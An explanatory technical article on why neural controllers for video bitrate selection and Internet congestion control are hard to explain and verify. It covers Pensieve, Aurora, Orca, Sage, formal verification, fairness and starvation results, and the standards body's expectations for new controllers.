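# Neural controllers in video streaming and congestion control: why they are hard to explain and hard to guarantee

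## How neural networks control video quality and sending rates

Adaptive bitrate streaming and congestion control are two control problems in sending data over the Internet. An adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm chooses the picture quality of each few-second segment of a streamed video. Congestion control sets how fast a sender puts data into a network it shares with other senders. Engineers long wrote the rules for both by hand, and such rules are called heuristics. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks, most of them small, to make these choices repeatedly from recent measurements. Such a network is called a neural controller, or learned policy. Some neural controllers are already in production, although tests have exposed severe failures in well-known ones. Anyone who has to approve one for users first needs to know what it measures, what it decides and what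 its designers rewarded it for.

### A buffer that fills and drains

A video service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk in several versions. A version's bitrate is the number of bits it uses per second of video, so a higher bitrate means a better picture and a larger file. The player on the viewer's device requests chunks one at a time and keeps the downloaded ones in a playback buffer. Each second of viewing removes one second of video from the buffer. A completed download adds a whole chunk, usually about four seconds, because the player cannot show any of a chunk until all of it has arrived. If the buffer empties, the picture freezes, which engineers call a stall or rebuffering.

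A four-second chunk of video encoded at 4.3 megabits per second (Mbps) contains 17.2 megabits. Over a 2 Mbps connection, it takes 8.6 seconds to download, and the buffer ends 4.6 seconds lower than it began. Encoded at 1.2 Mbps, the same chunk contains 4.8 megabits, downloads in 2.4 seconds and leaves the buffer 1.6 seconds higher.

The choice is hard because the player doesn't know how fast the connection will be. Speed can change within seconds, especially on a mobile network. *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) adds that the goals of sharp pictures, no stalls and few visible jumps in quality conflict, and that one greedy choice can drain the buffer and force low quality on the chunks after it.

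A player can also choose the bitrate from its buffer level alone, without estimating the connection's speed. Huang, Johari and colleagues (2014), in *A Buffer-Based Approach to Rate Adaptation*, proposed starting with only the buffer and then asking when a capacity estimate is needed. The resulting rules are known as BBA. In the version that Mao and colleagues used for comparison, the player takes the lowest bitrate while the buffer holds less than five seconds of video (the reservoir) and the highest once it holds more than fifteen. Over the ten seconds in between (the cushion), the bitrate rises with the buffer. Huang (2014), in *A buffer-based approach to video rate adaptation*, reports field experiments on millions of Netflix users between May and September 2013. Buffer-based control reduced the rate of stalls by 10–20% compared with a commercial algorithm then in use at Netflix, at a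 similar average video rate. A simple capacity estimate helped during start-up but was unnecessary after that.

RobustMPC, by contrast, plans ahead. It predicts the connection's speed from the last five chunk downloads, using their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to slow downloads. It then lowers this prediction based on its largest error over those five chunks. Using the lowered prediction, it evaluates every possible sequence of bitrates for the next five chunks (7,776 sequences if there are six bitrates), picks the one with the best predicted result, downloads one chunk and plans again. Mao and colleagues found that without this adjustment, the same planner could do worse than a naive rule that matches the bitrate to the predicted speed. But the adjustment can also be too cautious. On one synthetic, highly variable connection with an average speed of about 4.5 Mbps, the lowered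 prediction stayed around 2 Mbps, which kept picture quality poor even as the buffer kept growing.

A planner can pick the best sequence only if somebody has defined "best". The usual score is quality of experience (QoE), which Mao and colleagues took over from the earlier work on this planner:

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ · Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

Here Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q converts a bitrate into perceived quality, Tₙ is the stall time in seconds that chunk n causes, and μ is the penalty for one second of stall. The last sum penalizes each change in quality between neighbouring chunks. In the linear version, q(R) is the bitrate in Mbps and μ is 4.3, so one second of stall cancels the quality score of one chunk at the top bitrate.

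A player that fetches two chunks at 4.3 Mbps, drops to 1.2 Mbps for the third and stalls for one second gets 4.3 + 4.3 + 1.2 = 9.8 for quality. Subtracting 4.3 for the stall and 3.1 for the drop leaves a score of 2.4. A player that fetches all three chunks at 2.85 Mbps without stalling scores 8.55, although its average bitrate is lower.

The penalties in this formula reflect a judgement about what viewers mind, and other judgements are possible. Mao and colleagues also used a logarithmic score, on which extra bits count for less at high bitrates, and another score that favours high definition. Raising a chunk from 1.2 to 1.85 Mbps adds 0.65 to its quality term on the linear score and 9 on the high-definition one. The same player would therefore have to behave quite differently to do well on each of these two scores.

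### A sender that has to guess

A congestion controller has less to measure. Packets from many senders meet at a bottleneck link, where a queue holds what the link cannot carry at once and the router drops packets when the queue is full. The sender cannot see this directly because, as *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (2022) notes, the algorithm runs on the end hosts while congestion happens in the network. It has only the receiver's acknowledgements, from which it can work out delay, loss and throughput. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2019) stresses that a sender typically gets no explicit information about the link's capacity, the size of the queue, the number of competing senders or the rules they follow.

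If a bottleneck link carries 100 Mbps and a packet and its acknowledgement take 80 milliseconds for the round trip when the queue is empty, the path holds 8 megabits in flight, or about 670 packets of the usual size. This quantity is called the bandwidth-delay product. The congestion window, which limits how much unacknowledged data a sender may have in transit, should be close to it. A smaller window leaves the link partly idle. Doubling the window doesn't increase throughput, but it adds another 670 packets to the queue, if there is room for them, and lengthens the round trip to 160 milliseconds. If two senders share the link, each should have about half of the bandwidth-delay product in flight.

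Cubic, the default in Linux, treats packet loss as the sign of congestion. After a loss, it cuts the window by a fixed fraction. It then grows the window along a cubic curve, quickly at first, slowly near the size where the loss occurred, and quickly again to probe for spare capacity. Because it backs off only after a loss, it tends to keep queues full. It also backs off when a radio link drops packets at random, even without congestion. Jay and colleagues show that it fails to fill a 30 Mbps link on which 1% of packets are lost at random.

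BBR models the network path by estimating the bottleneck's bandwidth and the shortest round-trip time, and keeps the amount of data in flight near their product. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) places BBR between Cubic and the learned controllers, with higher utilisation than Cubic and no need for training.

No heuristic performs best in all conditions. Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023), in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, tested a range of heuristics over many emulated networks and counted a win whenever a scheme came within 10% of the best result. Vegas, an older heuristic that reacts to delay, won 39% of the tests in which it had the link to itself, more than any other scheme shown, but fewer than 1% of those in which it shared the link with Cubic. Cubic won 17% of the tests when alone and 67% when sharing. This unevenness is the main argument for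 training a controller instead of designing one by hand.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning develops a rule through trial and error instead of having a person write it. At each step a program, called the agent, receives some measurements (the state), chooses an action, and then receives a number (the reward) for how well things went. It is never told which action was right. The agent uses a neural network to map states to actions. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The weights start out random, so the agent's first choices are random too. Training changes the weights a little at a time, making actions more probable if they are followed by more reward than expected and less probable if they are followed by less. When the designers are satisfied, they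 freeze the weights and use the network in place of a hand-written rule.

A choice often affects reward only later. For example, a high bitrate now may cause a stall three chunks later. Training therefore aims to maximize the sum of all future rewards, with each step further ahead counting slightly less. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Pensieve uses, a reward 100 steps away still carries 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Jay and colleagues compared discount factors for congestion control. Training reached a good policy quickly at 0.99 and a reasonable one eventually at 0.5, but at 0, where only the immediate reward counts, it did not produce a useful policy.

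Two consequences of this method matter for approval. Training optimizes the network for the reward exactly as its designers wrote it, including any trade-offs they did not intend, and it covers only the conditions they supplied.

### Pensieve, Aurora, Orca and Sage

Pensieve chooses video bitrates. It takes 25 numbers as input: the measured throughput and download time of each of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each of six bitrates, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left, and the bitrate of the previous chunk. It outputs a probability for each of the six bitrates (300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second). In use, the player normally picks the most probable one. Pensieve is trained with the QoE of each chunk as the reward.

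Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve in a simple simulator that replays traces, which are recorded or generated sequences of network conditions. The simulator can simulate 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes, and a full training run took about four hours. In the 2017 results, average QoE was 12–25% higher than with the best existing scheme, usually RobustMPC, and within 10–15% of a planner with perfect knowledge of the future. On broadband traces, the lead was 15.5% on the linear score and 24.6% on the high-definition score, which rewards patience. In one example, the neural network filled the buffer at the lowest bitrate, then jumped to high definition and held it for nearly 80 seconds, a plan that extends well beyond five chunks.

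Most of this evidence comes from conditions close to the training data. The test and training traces came from the same two collections, one of American broadband and one of Norwegian mobile connections. Mao and colleagues also left out traces whose average speed exceeded 6 Mbps or whose speed ever fell below 0.2 Mbps, to avoid cases in which the choice of bitrate is trivial. That is a fair way to compare planners, but it reveals little about how they handle a connection that almost fails. Mao and colleagues also tested Pensieve in conditions less like its training data. It came first on three live networks, with ten sessions per scheme on each, and a copy trained only on synthetic traces had a QoE between 1.6% and 10.8% lower than one trained on the real collections.

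Aurora, the controller that Jay and colleagues introduced, sets a sending rate. It divides time into short intervals and computes three statistics for each: how fast delay is rising or falling, the ratio of current delay to the lowest yet measured, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. These are ratios and trends by design, so that a slow link and a fast one look alike to the network. With ten intervals of history, the setting in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), the input is 30 numbers. The output is a single number a, which changes the old rate x as follows:

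new rate = x · (1 + 0.025a) if a ≥ 0, and x / (1 − 0.025a) if a < 0

An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, and an output of −1 exactly reverses that increase. At a steady output of 1, the rate doubles in about 28 intervals.

The reward is 10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction. An extra 10 packets per second therefore offsets an extra 0.1 seconds of latency or five percentage points of loss. Jay and colleagues chose these weights to balance throughput against latency over their training range, which covered links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps with delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds. On much faster links, the same weights make throughput count for far more.

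Aurora generalized well for such a small network (two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units). It kept links of up to 128 Mbps almost full, although that was more than twenty times the capacity of the fastest link in training. On a link whose capacity changed every five seconds, it nearly matched BBR's throughput with clearly lower delay. It did badly at one millisecond of delay, where real packet processing added noise that the simulator had lacked. Aurora was trained only with one sender on one link, and Jay and colleagues acknowledged that it might treat other traffic unfairly. They also warned that a version trained against ordinary traffic could learn to cause packet loss to make competing senders slow down. Later tests supported the general concern. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, report that their earlier study found Aurora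 performed poorly in realistic settings, especially when several flows competed.

Orca keeps a heuristic inside. Cubic goes on adjusting the window with every acknowledgement, and at regular intervals a neural network corrects it. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, give the rule:

window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window, with a between −1 and 1

Orca, published in 2020, uses a neural network to adjust the congestion window set by Cubic. The network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, which multiplies the window by a factor ranging from a quarter to four, with a = 0 leaving it unchanged. A Cubic window of 200 packets can therefore become anything from 50 to 800. The network chooses a from recent values of six statistics: throughput, loss rate, queuing delay, the number of acknowledgements, the time since the last report and a smoothed round-trip time. Its reward is throughput minus a penalty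 for loss, with the result divided by delay and then scaled by the best throughput and lowest delay on record. Delays up to a set multiple of the minimum count as the minimum, so the network gets no extra reward for draining the last of the queue. A University of Toronto page describes Orca as the first pragmatic learned design that can outperform the best heuristics.

Sage is a neural congestion controller that learned from existing heuristics but contains none of them. Yen and colleagues recorded 13 congestion control schemes from the Linux kernel in more than 1,000 emulated environments, collecting over 60 million data points, and then trained a network on the recordings without sending any more packets. They wanted Sage to outperform the heuristics, so the training method favours recorded actions that led to better results than the alternatives, and it also learns from the bad ones. Sage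 takes 69 numbers as input, mostly averages, minima and maxima of delay, throughput and loss over three timescales, and outputs the ratio of the next congestion window to the current one.

Sage is trained with two rewards. One resembles Orca's. The other applies when a Cubic flow shares the link, and equals e^(−8(x−1)²), where x is the sender's rate divided by its fair share. This reward is 1 when the sender takes exactly its fair share, 0.14 when it takes half or one and a half times that share, and almost 0 when it takes double. Sage's network is far larger than Aurora's and has a recurrent layer of 1,024 units that carries information from one decision to the next. In 2023, Sage had about half the average delay of BBR's second version on highly variable links and about 20% higher utilisation on intercontinental paths. Its throughput on intercontinental paths was 1.4 times Orca's, at similar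 delay.

The designers measured these gains themselves, on tests they chose. In 2025, Mazilu and colleagues compared Orca, Sage and two other learning-based schemes with Cubic and BBRv3. They found that the schemes trained by reinforcement learning could use the available bandwidth while mostly keeping delay low. However, all the learning-based schemes fell behind when bandwidth and delay changed during a connection, the conditions that motivated much of this work.

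### Opacity and lack of guarantee

Critics often call neural controllers black boxes, which conflates two defects with different remedies. The first is opacity, meaning that nobody can read the reasons for a decision from the weights. The second is the lack of any guaranteed bound on the controller's behaviour on untested inputs.

Neural controllers are opaque compared with heuristics. BBA has two settings, a five-second reservoir and a ten-second cushion, and an engineer who changes either knows what will happen. The version of Pensieve in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) has about 103,000 weights when its layers are 128 units wide. About 95% of them are in one layer that mixes all six kinds of input, and none of those weights stands for "the buffer is low" or "the connection is getting worse".

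When something goes wrong, a neural controller's behaviour is harder to explain than a hand-designed one's. Mazilu and colleagues saw two flows of BBR's third version share a link unequally when the queue was large, and they traced this to the second flow leaving its start-up phase too early, with too low an estimate of the bandwidth. Orca's designers had argued that its reward and the way Cubic raises and cuts the window would make their controller fair. But in one set of tests, with a queue as large as the bandwidth-delay product, one Orca flow consistently took more than twice as much bandwidth as the other. Mazilu and colleagues offered plausible explanations for this kind of behaviour but cautioned that the underlying policy remains a black box.

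Neural controllers are hard to guarantee because testing can cover only a tiny fraction of their possible inputs. If each of Pensieve's 25 inputs could take only ten values, there would already be 10²⁵ combinations. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* that testing can expose flaws but cannot establish their absence, even in scenarios only slightly different from the tested ones.

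A readable rule can also have this second defect in full. Suppose BBA has 16 seconds in the buffer and requests a chunk at 4.3 Mbps, as its rule requires, and the connection then drops to 0.5 Mbps. If the player finishes the download, the chunk takes 34.4 seconds to arrive and the video freezes for 18.4 of them. The rule guarantees what the player will request, but not that the viewer won't have to wait, since that also depends on the network. Cubic's rule is equally readable and has the same defect. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) trained an adversary to vary a link's bandwidth, within limits, to hurt whichever controller was using it. Cubic's use of the link fell by 19% and Orca's by 12%.

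A guarantee also does not require anyone to understand the network. Orca's formula keeps the window between a quarter of Cubic's and four times Cubic's, whatever the weights are, because a lies between −1 and 1. This bound is weak, since a fourfold window can flood a queue and a quarter-sized one can leave most of a link idle. Stronger guarantees need a proof about the weights themselves. A verification program either proves that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set or returns an input that breaks it. Eliyahu and colleagues applied such a program to Aurora, Pensieve and a job scheduler for computing clusters. It proved that the systems meet some natural requirements and found concrete scenarios that violate others, without anyone having to work out what an individual weight means.

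## Deciding what the controller must guarantee

A verification program can check only exactly stated requirements. "The controller should be reliable" is too vague to check, and a good average score is no substitute for an exact requirement.

Suppose a video service's heuristic scores 1.00 in every session, while a learned controller scores 1.10 in 97% of sessions and 0.40 in the other 3%. The learned controller's mean score is 0.97 × 1.10 + 0.03 × 0.40 = 1.079, nearly 8% higher than the heuristic's, but in 3% of sessions its score is 60% lower. A service with a million sessions a day would have 30,000 of these bad sessions. If they all occur on one kind of connection, such as a crowded rural mobile network, the same people may have them every evening.

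A bigger test may not expose this. Large services run A/B tests, which give a new controller to a random share of users and compare the results. In *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior*, Arun, Arashloo and colleagues (2021) warn that the aggregate results may hide significant weaknesses in certain cases. An operator that spots such a case may still be unable to find the cause, because it cannot always see the network conditions behind the problem.

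A service can set a requirement for the tail as well as the mean, for instance that no more than one session in a thousand scores below 0.8. The learned controller in the example would fail this requirement. But the result still depends on the mix of connections in the test, and next month's mix may differ. A property does not depend on the mix, but to write one, an engineer has to specify the set of inputs, the required behaviour and how large a deviation counts as a failure.

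### Five kinds of requirement

Five kinds of requirement cover most of what an engineer would want from these controllers.

| Kind | Example | Who suffers when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: the controller never does X | With under four seconds of video in the buffer and every recent download slower than 1 Mbps, the player never requests a 4.3 Mbps chunk | The viewer, whose picture freezes |
| Liveness: the controller eventually does Y | On a link that stays half empty, the sender eventually raises its rate | The sender's own user, whose download crawls |
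| Robustness: a small measurement error never causes a large change | An error of one millisecond in the measured delay never changes the sending rate by more than 10% | The user, whose speed jumps about, and anyone sharing the link when it jumps up |
| Monotonicity: a change in one measurement never moves the decision the wrong way | If nothing else changes, more packet loss never raises the sending rate | Everyone on the link, since the overload feeds itself |
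| Fairness: connections that share a link get tolerable shares | Of two long downloads on one link, neither stays at more than twice the other's throughput | People using other applications or services |

A single violation refutes a safety requirement. A liveness requirement is harder to refute, because a sender that has not yet raised its rate might still do so. Refuting it requires showing that the sender will never raise its rate, for example by finding a cycle of states that repeats forever. Adding a deadline, such as "within 50 round trips", removes this difficulty by turning the liveness requirement into a safety requirement.

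Robustness and monotonicity both compare two decisions by the same network. Zangooei and colleagues write π(x) for the decision on input x, and robustness means that |π(x + s) − π(x)| ≤ d for every x in the stated range and every disturbance s that changes each measurement by at most ε. For monotonicity, only one measurement changes, in one direction, and d limits how far the decision may move in the wrong direction. How useful the property is depends on the choice of ε and d. For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and searched only for changes of three or more of its six bitrate levels, so a jump of two levels, from 1,200 to 2,850 kilobits per second, would pass.

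A requirement can also be too strict. The example in the table allows a sender to ignore packet loss, which is sensible on a radio link that drops packets at random. Cubic can't fill such links because it slows down when packets are lost, and a requirement to lower the rate after every loss would give every controller the same weakness.

A controller can be safe, robust and monotonic without being useful. For example, a player that always requests 300 kilobits per second satisfies all three properties. Zangooei and colleagues make the same point about a neural network with constant output, and treat these properties as safety checks for controllers that already earn good rewards.

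### Harm to people outside the service

A bad bitrate choice mostly hurts the viewer who gets it, so it shows up in the service's own scores, but a congestion controller can harm other people's traffic. Duke and Fairhurst point out in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* that when one sender fills the queue at a bottleneck, every connection through it waits longer. Video calls and games suffer most, but ordinary web browsing and video suffer too. The operator of that sender may see only its own high throughput.

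In *FRCC*, Agarwal, Arun and Seshan describe two people in the same house downloading from different content networks that both use BBR. The difference in round-trip time between the two paths can leave one person with almost no bandwidth. Something similar can happen with Cubic when one person is connected by cable and the other by Wi-Fi.

To turn "don't harm others" into a requirement, an engineer needs a measure of harm. The usual one, Jain's fairness index, equals 1 when all flows get equal shares and falls as the shares diverge. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* how the index can mislead. In two of their experiments, three BBR flows competed with one Cubic flow, and the index was 0.8 both times even though Cubic dominated the link in one experiment and BBR dominated it in the other.

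They prefer to measure what they call relative harm, which is the fraction of its solo performance that a flow loses when others arrive, minus the fraction it would lose with equal sharing. A flow that gets 50 Mbps alone would get 12.5 Mbps as an equal share when three others join, a loss of 75%. If it falls to 2.5 Mbps instead, it has lost 95%, and the relative harm is 0.2. An operator could require that a new controller's relative harm to Cubic stay below 0.1 on every link within a stated range of speeds, delays and queue sizes.

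### Whether heuristics come with guarantees

A readable rule doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and for most heuristics, nobody has shown that they meet requirements like these. Von Hippel (2025) observes in *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* that many Internet protocols lack even a mathematical definition of correct behaviour. He also analysed the standard retransmission timer, which determines when a sender treats a packet as lost, and found a case in which it could keep expiring wrongly forever on a stable network. In *Towards provably performant congestion control*, Agarwal, Seshan and colleagues (2024) list known failures of congestion control heuristics, including Cubic reaching only 2% of a link's capacity when the buffer holds six packets.

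Arun, Arashloo and their colleagues built a program called CCAC to look for such failures systematically. An engineer gives it the algorithm as logical formulas and a question such as "Can this sender use less than half of the link?" CCAC adds a model of a network path, with a queue, a link of fixed average speed and an extra delay of up to D seconds that any packet may face. The model contains no probabilities, so a rare pattern of delays counts as much as a common one. A solver then either finds a sequence of network events that would make the answer yes or proves that none exists within the time span examined.

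One of their subjects was the textbook scheme known as AIMD (additive increase, multiplicative decrease). It adds a constant to the congestion window every round trip and halves the window after a loss, but never twice for the same episode of loss. CCAC found that it could waste half of a link even with a generous buffer. On a path of 100 Mbps and 80 milliseconds, which holds about 670 packets, with a buffer of 1,340 packets and up to 80 milliseconds of extra delay, the failure would run like this:

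1. The path delays every packet by the extra 80 milliseconds, so the window grows to about 2,680 packets before the buffer overflows.
2. The first loss halves the window to 1,340.
3. A burst of losses from the same episode follows. The window stays at 1,340, but the sender no longer counts the lost packets as in transit and sends 1,340 new ones at once.
4. This burst overflows the buffer again, and the window falls to 670. With a round trip of 160 milliseconds, 670 packets fill only half of the link.

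Few engineers would find that sequence by reading the rule, even though it is only two lines long. CCAC also helped to prove that, from any starting state, AIMD's window eventually stays below a fixed limit equal to the amount of data the path can hold at its greatest delay plus the buffer's capacity.

Arun and colleagues proved that link utilization under Copa, a heuristic that reacts to delay, can fall to 50% but no lower if a single element on the path delays packets irregularly. With several such elements in a row, it can fall almost to zero. Utilization under BBR can also fall arbitrarily low. The proofs cover simplified versions of the algorithms with one sender at a time, and those for Copa and BBR assume that the sender knows the path's shortest round-trip time. They show that these outcomes are possible on a permitted path, but not how often they occur.

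### Why some fairness requirements conflict

*Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, 2022) examines competition between senders whose algorithms try to keep queues short, such as Vegas, Copa and BBR. On a steady path, these algorithms settle into a narrow range of delay. Real paths also add jitter, which is delay that varies for reasons other than the bottleneck's queue. Wi-Fi equipment, for example, may collect acknowledgements and release them together.

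Vegas, for example, adjusts its sending rate to keep a few packets, say four, waiting in the queue. Four packets of 1,500 bytes take 0.5 milliseconds to pass through a 96 Mbps link and 0.05 milliseconds to pass through a 960 Mbps one. An error of 0.45 milliseconds in measured delay can therefore change the sending rate tenfold, and Wi-Fi jitter can reach tens of milliseconds.

The general theorem concerns two flows that run the same algorithm over one link. It assumes that the algorithm is deterministic, that it always uses at least some fixed fraction of a link (even 1% is enough), and that its delay on a steady path settles into a band of bounded width. If jitter can exceed twice that width, then for any ratio, however large, some starting states and patterns of jitter permanently give one flow that many times the other's throughput. Arun and colleagues call this starvation.

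The proof uses the fact that infinitely many possible link speeds map to a limited range of delays, so two very different speeds must produce almost the same delay. It puts two flows on a link whose capacity is the sum of those speeds, and starts each in the state it would have reached alone on its own link. Small amounts of jitter then make the delays on the shared link match those each flow would have measured alone. Since its measurements are the same, each flow keeps sending at the same rate.

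The theorem proves that bad cases exist but not how often they occur. Some are easy to produce. Arun and colleagues ran two BBR flows with round-trip times of 40 and 80 milliseconds over an emulated 120 Mbps link. One averaged 8.3 Mbps and the other 107, even though BBR makes some random choices and so doesn't strictly fall under the theorem. With Copa, a one-millisecond error on a single packet was enough to cause a split of 8.8 to 95 Mbps. Cubic, which fills queues, was unfair by a factor of 3.2 in a comparable simulation. Its unfairness stays bounded if full buffers are the only cause of packet loss, but random loss on one of the two paths can starve a Cubic flow too.

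The proof applies whether or not a person wrote the rule. If a trained network's weights are frozen and the sender always takes its most probable output, the controller is also a deterministic function of past measurements. If it keeps links busy and settles into a narrow range of delay, it can starve a flow. Arun and colleagues could not rule out that machine learning might find a way to tell jitter from queueing, though they regard the problem as inherently difficult.

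Starvation is not inevitable for every algorithm. Arun (2022) noted in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* that an algorithm might avoid starvation if it kept delay bounded without letting it settle. Agarwal and colleagues achieved this in 2026 with FRCC, the first congestion controller with a proven bound on unfairness under jitter. FRCC deliberately makes delay vary by more than the jitter it must tolerate. With four flows and 10 milliseconds of jitter, it needs room for about 40 milliseconds of queueing. Its design does not yet handle very small buffers, packet loss, short transfers or competing algorithms, and the problem with competing algorithms alone would keep it off the public Internet for now.

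An engineer can also require less of the controller. If the possible sending rates lie within a known range, a controller can both limit unfairness and keep delay within a narrow band. In an algorithm sketched by Arun and colleagues, with a maximum delay of 100 milliseconds and jitter of up to 10 milliseconds, rates can span a factor of about 1,000 if no flow may get more than twice another's throughput, or about a million if the permitted ratio is four. *Contracts* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) identifies a broader trade-off of the same kind, among robustness to errors, fairness, the amount of congestion and the range of link speeds. A specification that requires the best of all four may therefore be impossible for any controller to meet, whether neural or hand-written.

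### What a readable rule is still worth

Heuristics may lack guarantees too, but an engineer who finds a fault in one can work out its cause and make a specific change to address it. The BBR failure that CCAC found is an example. BBR periodically sends a little faster to check for more bandwidth. In the counterexample, the increase was small and the path did not deliver the data any faster, so BBR never detected the spare capacity. Arun, Arashloo and their colleagues worked this out by hand and proposed a single change, doubling the rate at which BBR paces packets. Facebook had independently made the same change in its own version. With this change, CCAC found no case in which BBR left capacity unused in the long run, given an unlimited buffer. This is not a proof, and the change probably increases average delay, but engineers can see what it altered.

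A neural controller has no such quantity to adjust. The usual remedy is to train it further, which can change its behaviour everywhere. Zangooei and colleagues found that, after further training, Pensieve failed some requirements that an earlier version had provably met.

Even readable code can have effects its designers did not foresee, and BBR's did, at only about 900 lines. Its designers added a small constant to the congestion window so that computers that handle packets in batches could still reach high speeds. The algebra in the starvation paper shows that without this constant, any division of the link between two BBR flows can persist, including one that gives a newcomer nothing. An engineer tidying up the code might have removed the constant as a minor detail, but the formula is short enough for somebody to work out the consequence on paper.

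### What the standards body asks

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, set out its expectations for new congestion controllers in RFC 9743, edited by Duke and Fairhurst and published in 2025. The document sets few numerical thresholds and describes its criteria as matters to weigh, not as a checklist, but several of them correspond closely to the five kinds of requirement.

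Under extreme and persistent congestion, a sender should either stop or go into "full backoff", sending one packet per round trip and then waiting exponentially longer between packets. It must also back off if all feedback stops. It should avoid long queues and heavy loss. BBR's first version caused heavy loss when several of its flows shared a link with a buffer smaller than about one and a half times the bandwidth-delay product. Reviewers must also consider whether a new algorithm could harm other traffic more than existing standards do, whether it could starve other flows, and how it handles short transfers and sudden changes of path.

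A neural controller can in principle meet all of these demands on behaviour, but its design may not ensure that it does. Aurora's design, for example, does not ensure full backoff. Even with an output of −1 at every step, Aurora would need more than 260 intervals to fall from 670 packets per round trip to one, and its update rule does not force the network to give that output when losses are heavy. Orca's use of Cubic partly solves this problem, because if Cubic's window shrinks to one packet, Orca's cannot exceed four. For a purely neural design, the simplest solution is to impose the backoff with ordinary code outside the network.

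The demands on documentation are more awkward. Duke and Fairhurst value a written specification because it helps people understand how an algorithm works, predict its behaviour and suggest improvements. They also want independent teams to implement it, which can expose hidden assumptions. If a developer published a network's weights and the exact processing of its inputs, a second team could reproduce every decision without understanding any of them. Authors must also clearly explain any departure from the IETF's congestion control principles, which is hard if nobody has noticed the departure in the weights. However, the IETF may accept a single implementation if it is open source, widely used and demonstrably good for the Internet.

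None of this prevents an operator from deploying a controller. Cubic carried a significant fraction of Internet connections before anybody submitted a specification to the IETF, and Google deployed BBR widely in the same way. According to Ware and colleagues, all Google sites had moved to BBR's third version by 2025, although the IETF still requires it to coexist better with Cubic before it can become a standard. Duke and Fairhurst advise operators not to make experimental algorithms the default, and to use them only where somebody is actively measuring the results and can switch the algorithm off.

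## Measuring performance on real and unfamiliar networks

An operator can measure a controller in simulation, in emulation or in a trial on live users. Each method yields an average score that depends on the network conditions tested. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a controller was trained and the conditions in which it is used. Several neural controllers have lost their lead over heuristics in tests under such a shift.

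### What each kind of measurement can miss

A video simulator replaces the player and the network with a short calculation. It computes each chunk's download time by dividing the chunk's size by the throughput recorded at that point in a past trace. It can test two controllers under identical conditions, so chance differences in the network don't affect the comparison.

The calculation assumes that throughput would have been the same whatever the player had requested. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is false, using more than ten months of data from Puffer, a public streaming site. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so a player that requests small chunks may measure lower throughput than one that requests large chunks over the same path. A trace therefore partly reflects the controller that was running when it was recorded. Alomar and colleagues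 replayed traces from users of one heuristic, BOLA2, to predict buffer levels for BBA's users. The predictions looked more like BOLA2's buffer levels than BBA's.

This error can lead engineers to discard an improvement. A related heuristic, BOLA1, had caused more stalling than BBA on Puffer. Alomar and colleagues retuned it using a simulator that corrects for the bias, then tested the new version on live viewers. It caused 0.7 times as much stalling as BBA, whereas the standard simulator had predicted 1.34 times as much.

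The ranking of controllers also depends on the choice of traces. In *SABR*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared eight controllers in a simulator, including on three sets of traces kept out of training. On one of these sets, a simple buffer-based rule scored 139, Pensieve 138 and RobustMPC 122. On another, RobustMPC scored 1,075, the buffer-based rule 834 and Pensieve 652. The sets use different bitrates, so only the order within each is meaningful. An engineer deciding whether to replace RobustMPC with Pensieve would reach opposite conclusions from the two sets.

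Emulation runs the real software and sends real packets through a link whose speed, delay and queue the experimenter controls. It captures effects that a calculation leaves out, such as processing delays, but a single setting can change the result. Astraea, a neural congestion controller whose reward includes fairness, shared links almost perfectly in its designers' tests. Mazilu and colleagues found that the published configuration files turned on fair queuing, in which the router itself divides the link equally. With an ordinary queue, Astraea's sharing was very good within its training range, but not exceptional.

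A live trial uses real networks and real users, but no two users have the same conditions, so chance affects the results and the experimenter needs far more data. In a shared network, the two groups in a trial can also affect each other. In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) had ten applications share a link, each using either one or two connections. Those with two got twice the throughput of those with one, so an A/B test would have shown a 100% improvement. But when all ten used two, throughput was no higher than when all used one, and more packets had to be resent.

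In another of their lab tests, one congestion control algorithm appeared to deliver 150% higher throughput than another when a few flows used it, and 75% lower when most did. Throughput was identical whether every flow used the first algorithm or every flow used the second.

Spang and colleagues found the same problem in production at Netflix. During the COVID-19 pandemic, streaming services had reduced congestion by lowering the maximum bitrate for everyone. But in an A/B test on a congested network, the capped traffic had 5% lower throughput and 5% higher delay than the uncapped traffic. The uncapped traffic used the same links and could take up the capacity that the cap released. A separate experiment on two similar congested links confirmed that the cap helped. A trial on 1% of traffic is therefore weak evidence of how a new congestion controller will perform when it handles all traffic.

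### The Puffer trial

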